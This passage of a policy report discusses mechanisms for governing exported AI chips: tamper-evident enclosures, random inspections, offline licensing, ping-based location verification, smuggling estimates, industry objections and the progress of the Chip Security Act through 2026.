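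The design also depends on trustworthy people outside the chip. Auditors must confirm that every path through the circuit passes a lock, the foundry must build what they approved, and the issuer must protect its keys. Judging by experience with smart cards and payment terminals, Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block are enough once engineers add defenses against power measurements and electrical interference. Larger blocks would take up more of the chip than Petrie estimated.

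In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) instead concentrate the protection in one secure enclosure, where a separate processor monitors the AI chip and can control its use. Engineers could focus all their defenses on that enclosure, but an attacker would have only one barrier to beat. A LessWrong post, *Can hardware save us from software*, mentions a successful demonstration of an early prototype in November 2024 and says the devices are not yet ready for deployment. Ansari wrote that, as of April 2026, nobody had fabricated either design or tested it against physical attacks.

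### Seals and inspectors

Ansari reviewed the literature on 20 governance mechanisms and rated how close each is to use, on a four-category scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative." Ansari put hardware off-switches in the third category, "requires R&D," and rated the built-in limits on chip networking that a fixed set needs as "speculative." The ratings are Ansari's own judgments from published work, without laboratory tests or a formal survey of experts.

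The paper's main security argument is that hardware can be useful without being tamper-proof. Companies trying to avoid rules or fees will mostly look for weaknesses in firmware, which existing protections can address in principle. Well-funded non-state groups can also physically attack some chips. Protections against both only need to make cheating cost more than complying. States can do much more in a specialized laboratory, but Ansari considers it economically implausible for them to alter thousands of chips one at a time. The aim against states is therefore tamper evidence, meaning that an attack leaves traces an inspector can find.

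This approach follows that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors put seals on containers of nuclear material. A government can still open a sealed container, but it cannot easily hide that it did so. The method is practical for chips because inspectors can check a random sample. If an owner has tampered with 1,000 of 10,000 chips, an inspector who examines 30 at random has about a 96 percent chance of picking at least one tampered chip. If the owner has tampered with only 100, the inspector needs to examine about 300 for similar odds. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, so tampering on the scale that matters most would be the easiest to detect.

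This works only if tampering leaves marks that the owner cannot repair, and if the inspector can choose from all the chips. Ansari's view of states also applies only to attacks that a laboratory must repeat on each chip. A laboratory could instead take a few chips apart, find a flaw that all the chips share, and exploit it through software on the rest without touching their seals.

Inspectors can also be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the scheme used non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial numbers to replace equipment already shipped to China, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of everyone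 present and confirming that the equipment works. A signed reply from a running chip would be stronger evidence than a label, which can be copied.

They also propose that owners send chips in for inspection. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give each owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate, where staff could check it for tampering and send it back. An owner who had secretly sold the chip would have trouble producing it in time. BIS would first need a register of who owns which chips, along with trained staff and secure storage at each post.

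### Chips that no inspector can reach

Tamper evidence is of little use on a chip that has disappeared into a hostile country. A missed return request may reveal that the chip is gone, and investigators can then pursue the seller, but the new owner can break the seal and keep using the chip. The IAEA has a related problem with sites it does not know about. Its inspections of declared facilities failed to uncover Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s. Ansari notes that chips are harder to trace than nuclear material because they give off no radiation for border guards to detect.

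Petrie and Aarne match the type of tamper protection to what the hardware has to guarantee. Tamper evidence is enough to verify what a chip did, provided that someone eventually inspects it. Guaranteeing how a chip will be used in the future requires it to detect tampering and permanently disable itself before the attacker can get past the lock. Offline licensing for smuggled chips requires this second type of protection.

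A chip that detects tampering might blow internal fuses or erase the keys it needs to start. The sensors have to work during shipping and power cuts, so they need a battery or another source of power. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an enclosure whose physical irregularities generate the key. Opening it changes those irregularities and makes the key unrecoverable, even with the power off. Much of the existing protection was developed for smart cards and other low-power devices, but an AI chip uses hundreds of watts, so its enclosure has to let the heat out.

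False alarms would be expensive. According to Avellar and Grunewald, staff at one American supercomputing center replaced about 0.45 percent of its 1,056 Nvidia GPUs per year. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 would need 45 replacements a year. If each enclosure gave a false alarm once a century on average, the same cluster would lose another 100 chips a year. O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to test existing enclosures and sensors on AI hardware, which nobody had done extensively when they wrote. They suggest starting with FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture, if chip designers won't cooperate.

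## Policy trade-offs of controls built into chips

License checks, sealed enclosures and tamper sensors make a chip more expensive, and most of them do nothing for the customer, so a chip maker needs another reason to build them. The subtitle that Gonzales and his coauthors took from the BIS rule includes the word "exempt", which points to one. In countries where BIS bans the ordinary version of a chip, it might let companies sell a version that enforces limits on itself.

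### An exemption in return for a limit

BIS asked for ideas in 2023 but did not promise to exempt anything, so a company could have spent years on a design before learning whether it qualified. In December 2024 CNAS proposed a version of the bargain that would be safer for industry. The Commerce Department would first define security and governance features, and chips that had them would be exempt from any new restrictions. This would protect markets that were still open, whereas BIS had talked about reopening one it had closed.

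Building controls into chips would let the government target restrictions more precisely. CNAS expects the range of controlled chips to keep growing, because better chips and algorithms let developers reach a given dangerous capability with less hardware. Each expansion burdens more buyers who pose no danger. Limiting what a chip can do might spare them, if regulators can adjust the limit as training methods change.

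Allowing exports in exchange for built-in controls makes sense only while chips without those controls stay banned, and the government has weakened that ban. It let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 in 2025 and began considering exports of the H200 to China in 2026, although neither chip restricts how its owner uses it. A company that can sell fast chips without controls has little reason to pay to add them. In Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment similarly argued that location checks are useful only if the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips, and doubted that it would for much longer.

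### Sellers and buyers

In its January 2024 comments to BIS, the Semiconductor Industry Association wrote that more than 80 percent of American chip sales are abroad, and that China accounted for 35 percent in 2022. Chip companies use that revenue to fund research. The association mainly feared that foreign customers would "design out" American parts. It reported that even customers unaffected by the rules were avoiding these parts in case a later rule delayed their deliveries. It also warned that China could develop chips and chipmaking tools "good enough" to compete worldwide.

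Those comments concern export controls in general, but the reasoning also applies to a built-in lock, whose effect depends on the customer. A Chinese company that cannot legally buy Nvidia's best chips would compare a restricted version with a chip from Huawei, and might well prefer Nvidia's. A Malaysian company that can already get ordinary chips would be worse off if it had to take locked ones. Sellers would therefore benefit if locked chips were exempt from export controls in closed markets, but would lose goodwill in open markets if every chip had to have a lock. The government still has a reason to want locks on every chip, because smugglers would otherwise buy the ordinary ones.

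An exemption could also distort competition, because the first company with an approved lock could have the Chinese market largely to itself until its rivals caught up. The association asked BIS to speed up licenses for competitors' comparable products whenever it licensed one company's product.

Buyers mainly fear surveillance and remote shutdown. Both have a precedent in the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for officials to read private data. In 2025 Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Transformer linked their concern to American proposals to track chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or "kill switches" and that both were bad ideas.

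The fear of surveillance is easier to address than the fear of remote shutdown. A location check need not reveal anything about the owner's data or models, and it gives only a rough position. Offline licensing reveals somewhat more to the issuer, since a license specifies how much computing the owner may do. But offline licensing is meant to allow remote shutdown, so promising that a chip has no hidden back doors can't remove that fear. In their 2022 report on 5G, Gonzales and colleagues distrusted Huawei's legitimate maintenance connections because the supplier could abuse them years after the sale. A foreign buyer could object to American license renewals for the same reason.

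It is hard to predict how many buyers would leave. Transformer judged in 2025 that Huawei's chips were still far behind in quality and quantity, although China reportedly planned to triple its AI chip production the next year. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argued that tracking was not yet viable and could do more harm than good, particularly as Washington was negotiating AI deals with one country after another. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) suggests that verification could instead help such deals, because American officials might approve sales to countries they would otherwise consider too risky if they could check where the chips went.

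### The keys and the chips already sold

Whoever signs the licenses can switch off the chips. If BIS held the keys, a data center in Malaysia would depend on American trade policy, which has changed several times since 2022. Customers might trust the chip maker more, but it would be reluctant to cut them off, which is why Petrie wanted a regulator to approve licenses. Sharing the power among governments would reassure buyers but weaken enforcement somewhat. If six of nine regulators had to sign each license, it would take four refusals to stop a chip, so the US government alone could not cut off a customer or a smuggler.

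An exemption for new designs would not affect the chips that companies have already sold. Location checks have an advantage here because, Petrie told Transformer, Nvidia's documentation shows that its processors already contain the necessary key. A firmware update might be enough, though the chip's owner would have to install it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group in Washington, estimated that the update could take as little as six months.

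### The evidence on smuggling

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was his first public acknowledgment of smuggling into China.

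Huang also described Nvidia's concerns about Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. He learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centers, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang said Nvidia follows the export rules but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain, and that it was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates from the press.

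The number of chips smuggled into China is uncertain. AI Frontiers cites a CNAS estimate of about 100,000 controlled chips in 2024, with a range of tens of thousands to one million. Erich Grunewald of IAPS estimated that smuggled chips made up between a tenth and a half of China's AI training capacity. Transformer cites a *Financial Times* investigation that traced $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China in three months.

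A rough comparison suggests that the central estimate is plausible. In a separate case, smugglers sent about 8,000 chips worth $300 million to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company, or about $37,500 per chip. At that price, $1 billion buys about 27,000 chips, so $1 billion every three months would buy a little over 100,000 a year. This assumes that the three months were typical and that the prices were similar.

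Shell companies like the one in Malaysia are a common route, Grunewald told Transformer, and shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

Chinese developers can also use American chips without moving them. At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, cited reports that they were renting access to chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A location check wouldn't detect this, because the chips are where they should be. A license meter wouldn't identify the user, but the issuer could refuse to renew a data center's licenses.

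### How location verification works

Location verification leaves the chip working and shows officials roughly where it is. The version that many researchers favor is the timed, signed reply to a trusted server's message, or "ping." Light travels about 300 kilometers per millisecond and the signal has to go out and back, which gives the limit for a 10-millisecond reply:

10 ms × 300 km/ms ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

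The chip is usually much closer than this, because signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, cables follow indirect routes, and the chip needs time to sign.

If the server is in Singapore, the Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometers away, so a reply within about 13 milliseconds shows that the chip is not there or on the Chinese mainland beyond it. A round trip through fiber to a data center in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers away, takes at least 3 milliseconds, which leaves at most about 10 for detours and the chip's own delay. The test is much harder to pass near the Chinese border. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometers from it, so even a server in Hanoi would need a reply in less than a millisecond to show that a chip there was not in China.

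*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares this method with several others. It rates each on whether officials can verify the result, how accurate and secure the method is, and how easily officials can repeat it. The paper concludes that the best system would combine pings with physical inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

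| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Timed pings | Cheap to repeat for many chips | Little information until someone installs the chip |
| Site inspections | Inspectors can see and test the equipment | Costs rise with the number of chips and sites |
| Video inspections | Less work than a visit | Owners can stage or fake the video |
| GPS | More precise than pings | Weak signal inside data centers; easy to fake |

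CSET also considers pings more robust than mail-in inspections, the kind of check that Avellar and Grunewald proposed to carry out at American embassies.

Estimates of the cost of location verification differ. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* says a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A smaller network around the main smuggling routes would cost less. Renting existing servers, as researchers did to demonstrate the method on H100 chips, might also cost less. At the price per chip in the Russian case, $12.5 million would buy only about 330 chips. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial."

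Deciding how to act on the results of location checks is harder. CSET expects the checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but it also finds serious shortcomings that it thinks policymakers have neglected. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method provides little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is often when smugglers divert them. The first sign of diversion may be that a chip never responds to a check. By then the chip could be in China and its buyer could have disappeared, though investigators might still learn which reseller to watch.

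Chips with honest owners will also miss some pings because of repairs or network faults. If, for illustration, one chip in a thousand failed to answer each day, a fleet of 100,000 would produce 100 alerts a day. BIS has too few staff to follow up on that many, so it would have to wait for repeated failures or for groups of chips that stop responding together.

CSET recommends letting companies try different methods first. BIS could then require the best of them or continue to allow a choice. One organization should be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. It could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET wants an independent operator certified by BIS to run the servers, because a company checking its own customers would have a conflict of interest.

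Nvidia has started its own system. On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang's Senate testimony, it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It also promised to apply new Commerce Department rules on remote access worldwide. Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 chips and uses reply times and server data (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). The system is quick to introduce and reaches customers who already have their chips, but the seller does the checking, which is the conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid.

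### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on May 9, 2025, and a bipartisan group of representatives introduced a House version six days later. The bill originally required chips in categories 3A090 and 4A090 to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, starting 180 days after enactment. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use, as CSIS explains. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification. The same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked Congress for a technical review before it legislated.

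The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a longer and more flexible version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provision, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism that could reliably show whether someone had illegally diverted a chip. The department could choose among several kinds, including pings and "periodic on-site audits or inventories." Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that periodic inspections need not be random and that an owner with advance notice could move equipment before inspectors arrived. The department could fix this by requiring short-notice visits.

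The provision applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. As worded, it would not cover a chip that was already abroad and stayed with the same owner.

The Chip Security Act would not require either of the mechanisms in the 2024 RAND paper. Under a clause quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, nobody may interpret the act as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch. The group, which supports the bill, says it "explicitly forbids" these mechanisms, but the clause does not ban them. Chip makers could still build in offline licensing or fixed sets voluntarily, for instance in return for an exemption.

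In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." The objection is weaker against the committee's version, which would let the Commerce Department require only techniques that were feasible when the bill became law. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, disputed the objection in an interview with *MIT Technology Review* that November. He said Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

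Foster's account is plausible, at least for a basic location check. AI Frontiers reported in May 2025 that Nvidia had acknowledged it could develop a system to transmit limited data, including location. Nvidia began requiring such software less than three weeks after the interview. Neither fact shows that the system would withstand a determined smuggler.

The Chip Security Act's best chance of passage is now inclusion in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). In November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version. On November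 18, negotiations were continuing, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the license before the chip could connect. The bill would bring Congress much closer to the licensing that Gonzales and his coauthors discussed, and to the remote control that foreign buyers fear.
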